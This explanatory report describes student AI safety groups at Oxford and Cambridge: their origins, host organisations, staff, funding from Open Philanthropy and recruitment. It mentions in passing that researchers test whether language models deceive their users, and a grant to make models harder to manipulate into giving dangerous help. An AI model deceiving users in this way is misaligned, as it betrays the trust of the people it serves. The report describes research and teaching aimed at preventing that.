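# Student AI safety groups at Oxford, Cambridge and other British universities

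## What the groups are and how they began

Student AI safety groups are university-based organisations that teach people about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and help some of them move into research or policy work on those risks. The main group at Oxford is the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI, pronounced "oh-ay-see"), which has been independent since summer 2024. Its Cambridge counterpart, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), began in September 2022. Both are mainly for students, but working researchers also take part. Most of the available information about both groups comes from their own web pages, job adverts and forum posts.

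These groups use "AI safety" to mean research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm, chiefly catastrophic harm, from advanced AI. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) defines it in its profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, as "the problem of ensuring that AI systems don't cause catastrophic failures" as the systems grow more powerful. OAISI also gives catastrophic risk as its primary focus. CAISH argues on its mission page that AI capabilities are growing much faster than people's understanding of how the systems work. It says that a powerful system whose aims conflict with those of humans (a "misaligned" system) could be the greatest threat humanity has faced, yet few people work seriously on the problem. It adds that some projections put dramatic change decades away or less.

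Each step of that argument has critics, and a student can attend a reading group without accepting any of it. But the argument explains the choice of topics, and someone hoping to discuss copyright or biased hiring software will probably find those subjects at the edge of the programme. The groups also vary their wording with the audience. OAISI uses the much milder-sounding phrase "societal risks from advanced AI" on its public events calendar.

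AI safety work divides into technical research and governance. Technical researchers study and test AI models, for example by checking whether a language model will deceive its users. Governance work deals with laws, institutions, standards and company policy. BlueDot Impact, a course provider with origins in Cambridge, compiled a reading list on extreme risks, *AI Governance (2023)*, which covered regulation, standards and foreign policy.

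Britain also has a government body in the field, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced AI models and matters to students mostly as a possible employer. Ministers announced it at the November 2023 AI safety summit as the AI Safety Institute, with a mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity", according to Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024). The Labour government renamed it in 2025, and TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* presented the change as a turn towards cybersecurity.

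### Neighbouring kinds of organisation

General AI societies have a wider remit than safety groups. At Oxford's, called OxAI, safety is one interest among many. Its entry with the students' union, Oxford SU, gives its mission as ensuring that AI works for everyone's benefit and that anyone can learn about it. OxAI has advertised workshops on statistical learning and AI ethics, as well as a project to generate song templates for a virtual-reality rhythm game.

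Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Members of an EA group may choose to work on global health or animal welfare instead of AI, whereas a safety group focuses on AI from the start. Several safety groups grew out of EA groups or draw on the same funders, though, and some of their organisers came to the subject through EA. For instance, OAISI's president, James Lester, writes that he became concerned about extreme AI risks in 2022 through the EA community at Cambridge, where he was studying economics.

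Student groups differ from university research labs mainly in staff and purpose. Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) is an ordinary academic research group. In its spring newsletter, AIGI (2025) announced a new senior postdoctoral fellow to lead its work on AI safety, a programme supporting doctoral students in engineering and computer science, and reports for that year's AI summit in France. A student group awards no degrees and has few or no research posts. It relies on nearby labs for speakers, mentors and much of its credibility.

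The groups' activities take a few recurring forms. Talks and paper discussions require the least commitment, and often include a visiting researcher and a social afterwards. In an introductory course, small groups discuss set readings with a facilitator over several weeks. A bootcamp is full-time and teaches practical machine-learning skills. OAISI's bootcamp, ARBOx (Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford), spends two weeks on a shortened version of the syllabus of ARENA, a London engineering programme of four to five weeks. In a mentored project, such as those in CAISH's research programme, MARS, a small team works part-time on a research question under an experienced supervisor. Cambridge's ERA programme uses "fellowship" to mean a paid, full-time research post lasting ten weeks, but the "AI Safety Fellowship" that OAISI advertised in early 2025 was an introductory course of two hours a week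 for six weeks.

### The course that came first

The teaching material is older than either group. During 2021 EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism organisation, designed and ran an online course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work that people can.) Dewi Erwan ran the programme, and Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at the AI company DeepMind who had joined OpenAI's policy team, wrote the curriculum. In *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (October 2021), Ngo put the latest cohort at around 150 participants and 25 facilitators from around the world. He expected the course to be most useful to people with a background in mathematics, computer science or machine learning, but wrote it so that others could follow. The organisers grouped participants with similar training together.

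The next round ran from January to March 2022, online by default, with in-person groups where possible. Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, a community interest company, organised it and offered facilitators £800 each, according to *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme*. By then, organisers at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative had designed a second curriculum for the course, on governance, with Ngo's help. *AI Governance Course* set out an eleven-week version with readings and group discussions followed by a project, taking about two to four hours a week.

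Demand for the safety course outgrew its host. Jamie Bernardi, a Cambridge physics graduate, had taken on the course in 2021 and meant to keep up his own research alongside it, but the course soon took over, he told readers of his old college's magazine (Bernardi, 2023, *Jamie Bernardi*). In August 2022 he and his colleagues founded BlueDot Impact with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. The founders explained in *Announcing BlueDot Impact* that a separate organisation would let them "focus solely on the courses", which by then included one on alternative proteins.

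BlueDot Impact now gives a slightly different history. Its timeline starts with "reading groups at the University of Cambridge" in 2021 and places the first AI safety course, with 400 participants, in 2022. This fits poorly with Ngo's account of an international online programme already running in 2021, so "first" presumably means the first that BlueDot counts as its own. The later dates are easier to accept: a move to London in 2023 and headquarters in San Francisco by 2026, with more than 10,000 people trained in all. BlueDot is no longer a Cambridge organisation in practice, but its early curriculum became the standard first reading for student groups at both Oxford and Cambridge.

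### Oxford, 2022 to 2024

Oxford's first student group for technical AI safety began in January 2022. That September, its organisers described the first months in *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*. They had run speaker events, several cohorts of the Cambridge course and supervised research projects called "Labs", each of which took the supervisor about an hour a week. Their stated aim was to increase the number and quality of technical people heading for careers in safety research.

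They also chose to launch the OxAI Safety Hub as part of an AI group, OxAI, instead of an EA group. They thought this had worked well, because publicity aimed at people interested in AI reached a much larger technical audience than earlier publicity about EA had. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, supported the hub through a grant to Catherine Brewer and filed the grant under "growing and empowering the EA community", even though the hub did not recruit by appealing to EA.

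The organisers' verdict on their own model calls for some caution, because they later added a note to the post saying they no longer endorsed everything in it and had significantly changed their objectives and thinking. They also made the longer document behind it private.

The Hub's later history is harder to trace, partly because the names are so similar. A separate organisation, AI Safety Hub, started under Julia Karbing's direction, with two grants from Open Philanthropy for general field-building. The Oxford organisers later added a contact address at AI Safety Hub's domain to their post, which suggests that the two groups worked together or even merged for a time. The sources record no formal tie between either group and the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. In summer 2024, OxAI's Safety and Governance team left the society and became OAISI.

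The 2022 Hub and OAISI are best described as two successive efforts within one student society, OxAI, although the handover between them is inferred. Both dealt with AI safety, and OxAI's list of officers includes a Safety and Governance Lead, so the subject evidently had a settled place in the society. But OAISI traces its history only to the Safety and Governance team. OAISI's *Current members* lists Nick Marsh and Gracie Green as co-founders, and Marsh was a third-year student at about the time of his 2025 entry there, so he probably reached Oxford after the Hub had started. The Hub's results, such as the 65 people who signed up for its course in 2022, are therefore better treated as a predecessor's than as OAISI's own.

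### Cambridge, from 2022

CAISH has a clearer founding date, September 2022, given by Hannah Erlebach (2023) in *Cambridge AI Safety Hub is looking for full or part time*. On her forum profile, under the name hannah, she describes herself as the group's founder and a Cambridge mathematics graduate. She was its only full-time organiser until summer 2023. By then the group had run introductory reading groups on BlueDot's curriculum, two machine-learning bootcamps and a research programme of supervised group projects.

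Nobody seems to have published an account of how CAISH separated from EA Cambridge, but the available evidence suggests that it was once part of that group. Open Philanthropy gave Cambridge Effective Altruism the funding for Cambridge AI Safety Labs, a programme pairing students with experienced supervisors. The description of that programme closely matches the research programme on Erlebach's list. The two groups also worked from the same office in Sidney Street. CAISH's present host, Meridian, is EA Cambridge under a newer name, according to *Introducing Meridian*.

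People also moved between these bodies. EA Cambridge's *Our Committee* describes Robert Harling as director of the Meridian Office and a former community manager of the EA group. He also appears as associate director at ERA, the fellowship programme that Nandini Shiralkar founded. CAISH looks like one of several specialised projects that came out of the same small community.

BlueDot took the international course into its own organisation in August 2022, and CAISH started a month later to work on AI safety locally. This divided the work between them, though it is unclear whether the founders planned it that way.

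Erlebach stepped down in summer 2023 and advertised for a successor or a group of successors. By February 2025, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) had the equivalent of two full-time staff and was looking for a third, according to its *CAISH Full-Time Leadership* application form.

### What each group says it is for

OAISI believes that Oxford's AI safety community would benefit from an organisation devoted to supporting research and education there, and that Oxford has many capable people who have not yet encountered the field or do not work in it. It therefore aims to support the existing community through more and better conversations and projects, with more experienced people taking part. It also aims to introduce new people, "primarily Oxford students", to the field and give them structure while they build their skills.

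In an earlier version of the same statement, OAISI described the community as benefiting "particularly at the undergraduate level", a phrase it has since removed. The change is small, but it fits a group whose committee has included doctoral students and which advertises weekly dinners for researchers, called "Technical Roundtables". OAISI offers no figures for its second belief, that many capable people remain unreached, although most of its recruiting is based on it.

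CAISH began with a narrower aim. Its early mission statement commits it to technical research, "getting more people to do it, and doing it ourselves", and mentions full-time Cambridge researchers among the members. Doing research goes further than either of OAISI's two roles. Erlebach cited the city's concentration of safety researchers, particularly David Krueger's lab, as a reason to think the group could grow.

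The groups took up policy work later. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub says in its current students' union entry that it focuses on "both technical research and policy work". Oxford's 2022 group was technical by design, but OAISI calls AI safety a "sociotechnical issue" and also runs governance programmes. Law and politics students who decided in 2022 that these groups were for programmers may now find them relevant.

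The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) is only partly a student group. It describes itself on its group page as "students and professionals", and its leaders have been graduates in full-time posts. Harrison (2025), a co-director advertising for a colleague, wrote that the programmes target "both Cambridge students and global talent". A Cambridge undergraduate may therefore compete for some places with applicants from outside the university. OAISI is more like a typical student society, with a president who was studying for a master's degree, although it has also had a programme manager.

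The two groups openly copy from each other. When OAISI launched its bootcamp, the organisers wrote in *Apply for ARBOx* (2024) that the syllabus was inspired by CaMLAB, a similar programme run by "our counterparts in Cambridge".

There is more evidence of activity in 2026 for OAISI than for CAISH. *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) shows that OAISI scheduled its fourth bootcamp for 28 June to 10 July at Trajan House in Oxford. OAISI also supplied volunteers for a one-day research conference on 14 May, described in the Technical AI Safety Conference's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*. The latest evidence for CAISH is its students' union entry, which was current in August 2026. Such an entry can stay up after the activities it lists have ended, so prospective members may want to check the term's dates with the group.

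| | OAISI (Oxford) | CAISH (Cambridge) |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | Summer 2024, out of OxAI's Safety and Governance team; an earlier OxAI safety group dates from January 2022 | September 2022, by Hannah Erlebach, out of the EA Cambridge community |
| Form | Independent initiative with a largely student committee and a programme manager | Group of students and professionals with full-time staff, housed under Meridian |
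| Main programmes | Six-week introductory fellowship; ARBOx bootcamp; reading groups and researcher roundtables | Six-week Fast-Track introductory course; MARS research programme; paper discussions |
| Latest activity found in 2026 | Fourth ARBOx, scheduled for 28 June to 10 July | Students' union entry, August, listing Fast-Track and MARS |

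## Hosts, offices, staff and money

A reading group needs little more than a borrowed room and a mailing list, but an office or an employee requires someone to sign a lease or an employment contract. In Cambridge, a company called Meridian employs CAISH's staff and runs their office. At Oxford, OAISI ran for about a year without employees, then advertised for one of its own.

### Choosing a legal form

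The cheapest option is to register as a student society with the university or the students' union. Rules vary, but a registered society usually gets a place in the societies directory, a stall at the freshers' fair and easier access to university rooms. It normally needs a constitution, named officers and some form of accounts. Registration does not normally make it a company. In English law an ordinary club is an unincorporated association with no legal existence apart from its members, so the people who sign a contract on its behalf can be personally liable for it. A committee can accept that risk for small purchases such as food, but probably not for a salary.

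The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) is listed in the Cambridge students' union directory. Its entry has a list of activities and a contact link but nothing about fees, grants or duties, so it is hard to tell what CAISH gets from the listing beyond visibility. That may be enough, since a first-year looking through the directory will come across the group but has no reason to look up Meridian.

Independence gives OAISI's organisers control of the name, the programme and the budget. OAISI's *About Us* calls the group both an "independent organisation" and a "society", and names no company, charity or trustees. The group's legal status has mattered more since it set out to hire, because an employee needs an employer that exists in law. Organisers who set up their own company take on annual accounts, official filings, payroll and insurance, which takes time away from running reading groups. OAISI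 also gave up OxAI's technical audience when it left, and has to build its own.

Meridian Impact CIC hosts CAISH. Harrison told applicants in 2025 that Meridian would be their employer and that it provided CAISH's office and operational support. Companies House's *Company Overview for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* classes it as a company limited by guarantee and a community interest company (CIC), a form for businesses that must use their assets for a stated public benefit. Meridian is therefore not a charity, which means it faces lighter regulation but does not get a charity's tax reliefs. Until 8 May 2024 it was called Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, so it is the same legal body that organised the 2022 AGI Safety Fundamentals course.

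A host appeals to a small group because it already has a payroll, a bank account and a bookkeeper. It can also make hiring from abroad possible. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub, for example, offered to sponsor visas for its 2025 leadership post. Sponsoring a work visa in Britain requires a Home Office licence, which a committee of undergraduates would struggle to get.

In return, the group gives up some control, because students who join CAISH presumably have no vote on who directs or owns Meridian Impact CIC. Companies House's *Filing history for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* shows that in June 2023 Robert Harling replaced Eve McCormick as a director and as the company's "person with significant control", a term for someone with powers such as casting more than a quarter of the votes or appointing most of the board. More recently, *Meridian Impact Cic*, an entry on the company-data site CorpSignals,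 listed six directors and one owner.

The host and the group have also become harder to tell apart. CAISH's advert *Help shape the future of AI safety research in Cambridge*, with a deadline of 1 August 2025, was for a programme manager on the CAISH team. But the post included work on the Visiting Researchers Programme, which Meridian advertises as its own, and a say in "where talent, money, and time are dedicated" as Meridian grows. Sharing a post makes sense for two small organisations, but an outsider or a funder cannot easily tell whose strategy the manager is carrying out.

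A new group with no staff probably needs no host beyond the students' union. Once it has money for a salary, finding a host organisation looks better than setting up a company, provided that the group and the host agree in writing early on who keeps the name, the mailing list and the unspent grant if they separate.

### Offices and borrowed rooms

CAISH wrote in 2025 that more than 100 "researchers, technologists and founders" worked from the Cambridge hub. This figure covers everyone in the shared office, including people in biosecurity and related fields as well as AI safety, so it does not show how many students use the hub or how many people belong to CAISH.

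The *Membership Application* of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) offers members "priority consideration" for office space, but does not guarantee a desk. Members also get regular paper discussions with invited researchers, and priority for a winter workshop and for CAISH's research programmes and bootcamps. Applicants should already know the field well, for example from the introductory course. In early 2025, CAISH told job applicants that its office was on the second floor without a lift, and offered to discuss adjustments. Students who cannot manage stairs may want to ask about the venue before signing up for anything there.

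Teaching and talks tended to take place in university and college buildings, while smaller and more sociable events were usually held in the office. Meridian's calendar for one autumn term had a weekly CAISH social, a joint evening with a biosecurity group, and coworking sessions that EA Cambridge ran in Meridian's rooms. A course on language models and AI agents met weekly in a lecture room at the university's engineering department, and another organiser, UK AI Forum, held research talks there and at St John's College.

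OAISI pays for access to a shared office that it does not run. In a June 2025 job advert, *Operations manager*, it promised free weekday lunches, a gym, research seminars and games nights there. In spring 2025 it also held student project evenings in the university's computer science department, every Thursday of term from five to nine, with pizza and project ideas for people who came without one. A group that cannot afford an office could run similar evenings for very little money, but its students would miss the chance meetings with working researchers that happen over lunch in a shared office. Those meetings are the main argument for shared offices and the reason the London Initiative for Safe AI has one too.

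### Volunteers and paid staff

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) relies on paid staff. In early 2025 it sought a third full-time organiser and offered a salary of roughly £45,000 to £56,000. CAISH's *What I love about AI safety fieldbuilding at Cambridge* described the recruit as a likely "co-director" or "deputy director" with considerable freedom over priorities. CAISH later advertised for a programme manager to help manage the MARS research programme, design workshops and lectures, organise journal clubs and keep in touch with students and senior researchers. CAISH claims that its first two staff built one of Britain's most active "talent pipelines" in AI safety, but it gives no comparison with other groups, so the claim is best read as advertising.

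Students at Oxford ran OAISI before it sought its first employee. The committee it listed in about spring 2025 had a second-year undergraduate as president, and its members ranged from a first-year to a doctoral student. That June, OAISI advertised for an operations manager, "our first employee", to work closely with the leadership committee, handle daily operations, finances and publicity, and coordinate fellowships and events. A later list from OAISI includes a programme manager, a philosophy graduate who works on operations, community building and programme design. She probably fills the advertised post under a different title.

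Both groups have paid staff. CAISH's employees decide what the programmes are, whereas at OAISI, as far as the advert shows, an employee supports a committee made up mostly of students. The Oxford arrangement costs less and leaves students with more to do. It also means that a new graduate works for people who are sitting exams.

The pay at OAISI is uncertain. One job board listed its advert for an operations manager at €60,000 to €80,000, while the copy on another board, *Operations Manager*, listed £30,000 to £40,000. Both ranges look like the boards' own estimates.

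### Cambridge's research centres

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies threats to humanity's survival, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence studies the nature, ethics and social effects of AI. The university's Institute for Technology and Humanity lists the directors of both centres on its *People* page, with Sonja Amadae at CSER and Rachel Adams at the Leverhulme Centre.

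CSER and the Leverhulme Centre seem to be connected to CAISH by location. The four past speakers that CAISH names came from Krueger's part of the university, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and GovAI, a governance research centre. None came from CSER or the Leverhulme Centre, though the list ends with "many more". The two centres serve students as parts of the university, through public events, teaching and academic supervision. A student who wants to hear about present-day harms from AI, or the case against putting catastrophe first, may well get more from the Leverhulme Centre than from a safety group.

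David Krueger's group mattered more to CAISH, through a personal tie to Krueger. He researched deep learning and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. According to Center for AI Policy's *David Krueger*, he was also a research director at UK AISI. He spoke at CAISH members' meetings, and Hannah Erlebach gave his lab as a reason to expect CAISH to grow. A professor like this gives a student group a nearby speaker, doctoral students who can lead discussions, and a name that other guests recognise. Krueger has since moved to the University of Montreal, so he is no longer a reason for a prospective student to choose Cambridge, although CAISH's membership page still gives his Cambridge affiliation.

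Meridian has a formal tie to CAISH. It provides desks, operational help and jobs, for which it is the employer. According to *Visiting Researcher*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's website, Meridian also offers research places lasting three to twelve months, with a workspace, a research manager and help with visa costs. They are open to graduates of MARS, ARENA and similar training programmes who want to move into full-time research, and to doctoral students, postdocs and established academics. The listing is labelled as AI-written, so it is worth confirming the terms with Meridian. Undergraduates are unlikely to get one of these places, but may well meet the people who have them.

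### Oxford's research centres

Oxford once had the best-known centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. It did much of the early academic work on catastrophic risk from AI, and closed on 16 April 2024. The institute's closing statement blamed its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining contracts. OAISI became independent that summer, so the institute has never supplied it with speakers or supervisors, and any remaining link is through former staff who stayed in Oxford. The closure is also a warning about hosts, because a willing donor could not help the institute once the faculty would not let it raise money or hire.

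The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is now the most obvious neighbour for students interested in policy. According to its *About* page, it covers both the technical and policy sides of governance and is led by Robert Trager, a specialist in international relations, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning. The Oxford Martin School's page for *Agentic inequality* lists Fazl Barez as the initiative's technical director, and a technical student might reasonably start with him.

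The initiative offers supervision and jobs, mostly for people further on than the typical OAISI member. The University of Oxford advertised for a *Programme manager* to match doctoral students with supervisors in its technical governance programme. Its advert for a *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026) offered £49,119 to £58,265 for a one-year post, with a possible second year, studying AI systems that keep learning after release. Applications for both jobs went through the university's usual process. The initiative and OAISI are both in Oxford and share a funder, but there is no sign of a formal agreement between them.

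OAISI has used the computer science department's rooms, and many of its organisers have studied there. Most of the spring 2025 committee were studying computer science, alone or with philosophy, and one was doing a doctorate in it. Such students can ask a lecturer to supervise a safety project as part of their degree, without OAISI's help. They can also join the department's own safety research. Lin Li and Yarin Gal won $371,000 to make language models harder to manipulate into giving dangerous help, according to the University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety*.

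Trajan House is an office building that has housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and, during the institute's last years, the Future of Humanity Institute. OAISI chose it for the fourth ARBOx bootcamp. It may also be the shared office with a gym and lunches described in OAISI's advert, which does not name the building. Students who work there are near people in the field, but those people are not obliged to make time for them.

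### Who pays

Almost all the documented money comes from one American grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) traces its achievements to a founding partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Most of the grants to the student groups and neighbouring organisations are still listed under the old name.

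CAISH received £164,884 from Open Philanthropy for events, programmes, fellowships, retreats, staff salaries and other expenses. The grant entry has no date or period. At CAISH's own salary figures of £45,000 to £56,000, three full-time staff would cost £135,000 to £168,000 a year before employer's contributions, so the grant would pay them for about a year and leave little or nothing for the other expenses.

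The host, Meridian, has received more funding. Open Philanthropy's *Meridian — Operating Costs* records £717,807 over three years for the same kinds of activity plus the office, and Good Ventures' *Meridian — Operating Costs* dates the award to September 2024. If the three years began then, the money will run out around September 2027, so anyone thinking of joining the staff or planning a long programme in Cambridge may want to ask what funding will follow.

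OAISI's grants are much smaller. Good Ventures lists two, totalling £23,575, both for access fees at the shared office. Open Philanthropy puts the first at £14,500, which leaves £9,075 for the second. Neither covers a salary, so OAISI must have paid its employee from another source.

The table also lists the same funder's grants to earlier groups and neighbouring organisations. The figure for the ERA fellowship comes from Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship*, a copy of the funder's record. The figure for the governance initiative comes from Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*.

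| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Date | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISH | £164,884 | Programmes, events, salaries | Undated | Open Philanthropy |
| Meridian | £717,807 over three years | Programmes, events, office, salaries | September 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge AI Safety Labs, through Cambridge Effective Altruism | £21,200 | Supervised student research | Undated | Open Philanthropy |
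| ERA | £611,738 | Summer research fellowship | Updated April 2025 | Longterm Wiki |
| OxAI Safety Hub, through Catherine Brewer | £10,540 | General support | Undated | Open Philanthropy |
| OAISI | £23,575 in two grants | Office access | Updated September 2025 | Good Ventures |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | £4,251,555 over four years | Technical governance programme | March 2025 | Good Ventures |
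| Lin Li and Yarin Gal, Oxford | $371,000 (about £274,000) | Safety of language models | Undated | University of Oxford |

Excluding ERA and the university's researchers, the Cambridge organisations in the table received about £904,000 and the Oxford ones about £34,000. The difference for students is smaller than these totals suggest, because Meridian's share supports an office of people who are mostly no longer students. The gap still helps explain why CAISH could hire in 2022 or soon after, while OAISI did not hire until 2025. The large sum in Oxford went to the university, where it pays for postgraduates, postdocs and visiting academics.

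### One funder and one community

The grant records show no conditions on what the groups teach, but a funder can still influence a group without setting any. Organisers know who will read their next application, so they may be quicker to add a session on a subject the funder supports than one on, say, labour conditions in data labelling. They may not notice that they are doing this.

Meridian and CAISH invited researchers to Cambridge from 6 to 12 April 2025 to turn their ideas into proposals ready to submit to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was also paying for the office and supporting the organisers, so it was judging research plans that people wrote in a place it funded. Academics write proposals for research councils too, and this is generally accepted, but they can usually apply to more than one council, and their students don't learn what counts as a good question in a building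 that the council pays for.

Shared offices add to the effect. A student at Meridian meets mostly people who have already decided to devote their careers to catastrophic risk from AI. Those people give the talks, know about the vacancies and write the references. A newcomer with doubts can easily conclude that all informed people agree, because the informed people who disagree work elsewhere.

Meridian, at least, has several kinds of funder. In 2025 it was managing about £4 million from government bodies, research councils and major philanthropic organisations, according to its *Director of Finance & Operations*. Open Philanthropy's three-year operating grant would make up about 18 per cent of that, though the funder's true share could be higher because the £4 million might include its other grants. Even so, a body with public research money has to satisfy people outside the effective altruism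 movement. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has also widened its own sources of money. It reported directing over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by mid-November. That makes it less dependent on one couple, but doesn't help a student group that depends on its grants.

Neither CAISH's *Mission* nor OAISI's description of itself mentions a funder, let alone answers this worry. OAISI comes closest in its list of common questions, where it refers sceptics to collections of objections to the case for AI risk and invites them to come and talk. That is a fair offer, but the collections exist to answer the objections. The rest of the recommended material also favours the case for AI risk. It includes BlueDot Impact's courses, the podcast of 80,000 Hours (a careers organisation from the effective altruism movement) and *Import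 AI*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Much of this material is good. Few of its authors doubt that the problem is real, though some disagree sharply with one another about what to do.

On balance, the worry seems justified as a concern about selection, though nothing here suggests that the funder dictates a syllabus. A group could easily address much of the concern by naming its funders on its website and inviting one serious critic each term, such as someone from the Leverhulme Centre. If it doesn't, students can still go to that critic's lectures themselves.

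### When the organisers graduate

An undergraduate who joins a group in the first year and helps to run it in the second has perhaps a year left before finals. When that student leaves, the group can lose the mailing list password, a half-written grant application and the knowledge of which researchers will come to evening events. It can also lose track of its former participants. Nobody notices this at the time, but three years later the group cannot tell a funder what became of them.

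In one weak handover at Oxford, the 2022 organisers made their planning document private, though a new committee could have used their results, including their mistakes.

The next change of leadership went better. Four of the six people on OAISI's spring 2025 list were still on the later one. Rohan Selva-Radov, president in his second year, had become an adviser in his third, and James Lester had moved up from the committee to replace him. Two others stayed on as committee members, one of them after finishing his degree. Keeping the old president as an adviser costs nothing and means he can help when problems come up. But Lester was also on a master's course, so the group would soon have to replace him too.

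Paid staff help because their schedules don't depend on exams. OAISI's 2025 advert listed finances, events and publicity, the duties that suffer most when a committee changes in June. OAISI also promised its recruit check-ins with experienced organisers of safety groups around the world, so some of the know-how now comes from outside Oxford.

But employees also leave, and their contracts can be shorter than a degree. CAISH's leadership post was to run from March 2025 to June, according to Harrison, or to August, according to the application form. Both said renewal for the next academic year was highly likely. The post therefore guaranteed four to six months of work to someone expected to help direct the organisation. Short grants naturally lead to short contracts, which push staff to look for other work just as they have learned the job.

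Erlebach, then the only full-time organiser at Cambridge's CAISH, stepped down in summer 2023. Within the same few months, the host company changed its director and lost its secretary, according to Companies House. CAISH survived and later grew. The company, its bank account and the office on Sidney Street were still there for the next organisers, which is probably the best argument for having a host. The danger is that students stop learning how to run the group because somebody else always does it. If the grant then ends, they lose their organisers and have no committee ready to take over.

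## Recruiting technical and policy students

Undergraduates leave after three or four years, so a student group has to find new members every autumn. Many of the people it meets in October will come to only one event. The organisers in Oxford and Cambridge therefore offer a series of steps, from free pizza to a place on the committee, each taking a little more of a student's time.

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) is open about wanting to draw students into the field. In *Join Cambridge AI Safety Hub's Leadership* (2025), it advertised for a manager to build the systems that move people from being "interested in AI safety" to working on it. On its home page, CAISH calls its courses a pipeline into its research. Students can take a course just to understand the subject, but the organisers will probably hope they go further.

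### From a first event to the committee

Most student societies meet newcomers at the freshers' fair, a hall full of stalls at the start of the academic year. CAISH's listing with the students' union would normally entitle it to a stall. CAISH has also held a start-of-term social for newcomers at its Sidney Street office to present the term's courses, research programmes and events. OAISI held a series of introductory talks for newcomers in early October, with Orshi Dobe, Suryansh Mehta and Michael Aird as speakers.

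CAISH asked people coming to its social how they had heard of the group, and recommended that they give a personal email address. It gave no reason, but university addresses usually stop working some time after graduation, and a personal address would make it easier to find out years later what became of members.

Department mailing lists reach students who would walk past a stall. On 23 April 2026, ten days before the application deadline, Oxford's Mathematical Institute carried a notice in its bulletin about MARS, the Cambridge group's part-time research programme. MARS had more than 20 projects on offer, and CAISH (2026) described five that it thought would interest mathematicians. One used category theory to model how agents reason about each other. The same kind of notice would work for a law or politics faculty with a different choice of projects.

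OAISI's *Get Involved!* puts the weekly mailing list first, followed by an event and then a conversation with an organiser over coffee, on a walk or by phone. By default the newcomer meets the programme manager, Juliana Eberschlag. This conversation may well be the most useful step for a student, because an organiser knows which courses are about to open and can say frankly whether one is a poor fit. The student can also raise doubts that would feel awkward in a room full of enthusiasts. But half-hour conversations with sixty newcomers would take thirty hours, which a committee of volunteers can hardly spare in the first weeks of term.

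Talks work best when a social follows. Oxford's 2022 organisers thought that much of the value of their speaker events came from the friendly socials afterwards, which many of the audience stayed for. CAISH has used the same format. Meridian's *CAISH x Cam Biosecurity Hub* advertised a joint evening with a biosecurity group. The speaker was Richard Moulange, who works on biological risks from AI at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Questions, food and the weekly social followed his talk. The evening was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. A talk gives strangers something to discuss, so a student who knows nobody may find this format easier than an ordinary social. The weekly social is also open to newcomers, but they have to register to see the address.

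OAISI's more recent events were lighter. Its calendar, which seems to date from spring 2026, listed two pub socials, three pizza picnics in Christ Church Meadow and two drop-in sessions at Trajan House for students applying to summer programmes. It listed no talks or reading groups, though the mailing list may have. Applications to competitive programmes often include questions about a field the applicant has only just discovered. Other groups could easily copy the drop-ins, since they take little more than an hour with someone who has filled in the same form.

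An introductory course usually comes next, and after that the two groups differ. At Cambridge, a student who knows the basics can apply for CAISH membership, which gives access to paper discussions and priority for a weekend workshop in winter. Membership is therefore much narrower than in most student societies, where anyone who pays a few pounds can join.

OAISI invited Oxford students who wanted a more hands-on role in the group to apply for its 2025–26 General Committee. It did not specify what members would do, but the work probably includes booking rooms and welcoming newcomers. This would teach students more about running a group than a paper discussion would, though less about AI.

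### The Oxford figures from 2022

The most detailed recruitment figures for either city come from OAISI's predecessor, the OxAI Safety Hub. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* covers roughly the hub's first eight months, from January to September 2022. The organisers held nine speaker events, which each drew 24 to 73 people. According to their surveys, an average of 69 per cent of the audience had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Sixty-five people signed up for the introductory course, in 11 cohorts, and 57 per cent of them had a STEM background. At least two people who had never encountered AI safety or effective altruism before that spring's events went on to a summer bootcamp at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California.

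The course had about six people per cohort, and about 37 of the 65 had a technical background. Attendance at the nine talks ranged from 24 to 73, so the total was between 265 and 608. That total counts people once for each talk they attended, so the number of different people could be as low as 73.

Nobody can work out what share of the audience went on to the course, because the total number of individuals in the audience is missing and some of the 65 who signed up may never have gone to a talk. The organisers also did not report how many finished. Signing up takes only a few minutes, so the number still attending in the last week could be much lower than 65.

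The fall from 69 per cent to 57 per cent is also hard to interpret. It might mean that the course appealed more to humanities students than the talks did. But the difference could easily come from how the organisers counted. The survey may have missed many of the people in the room, and a simple average across nine events would give a small audience the same weight as a large one.

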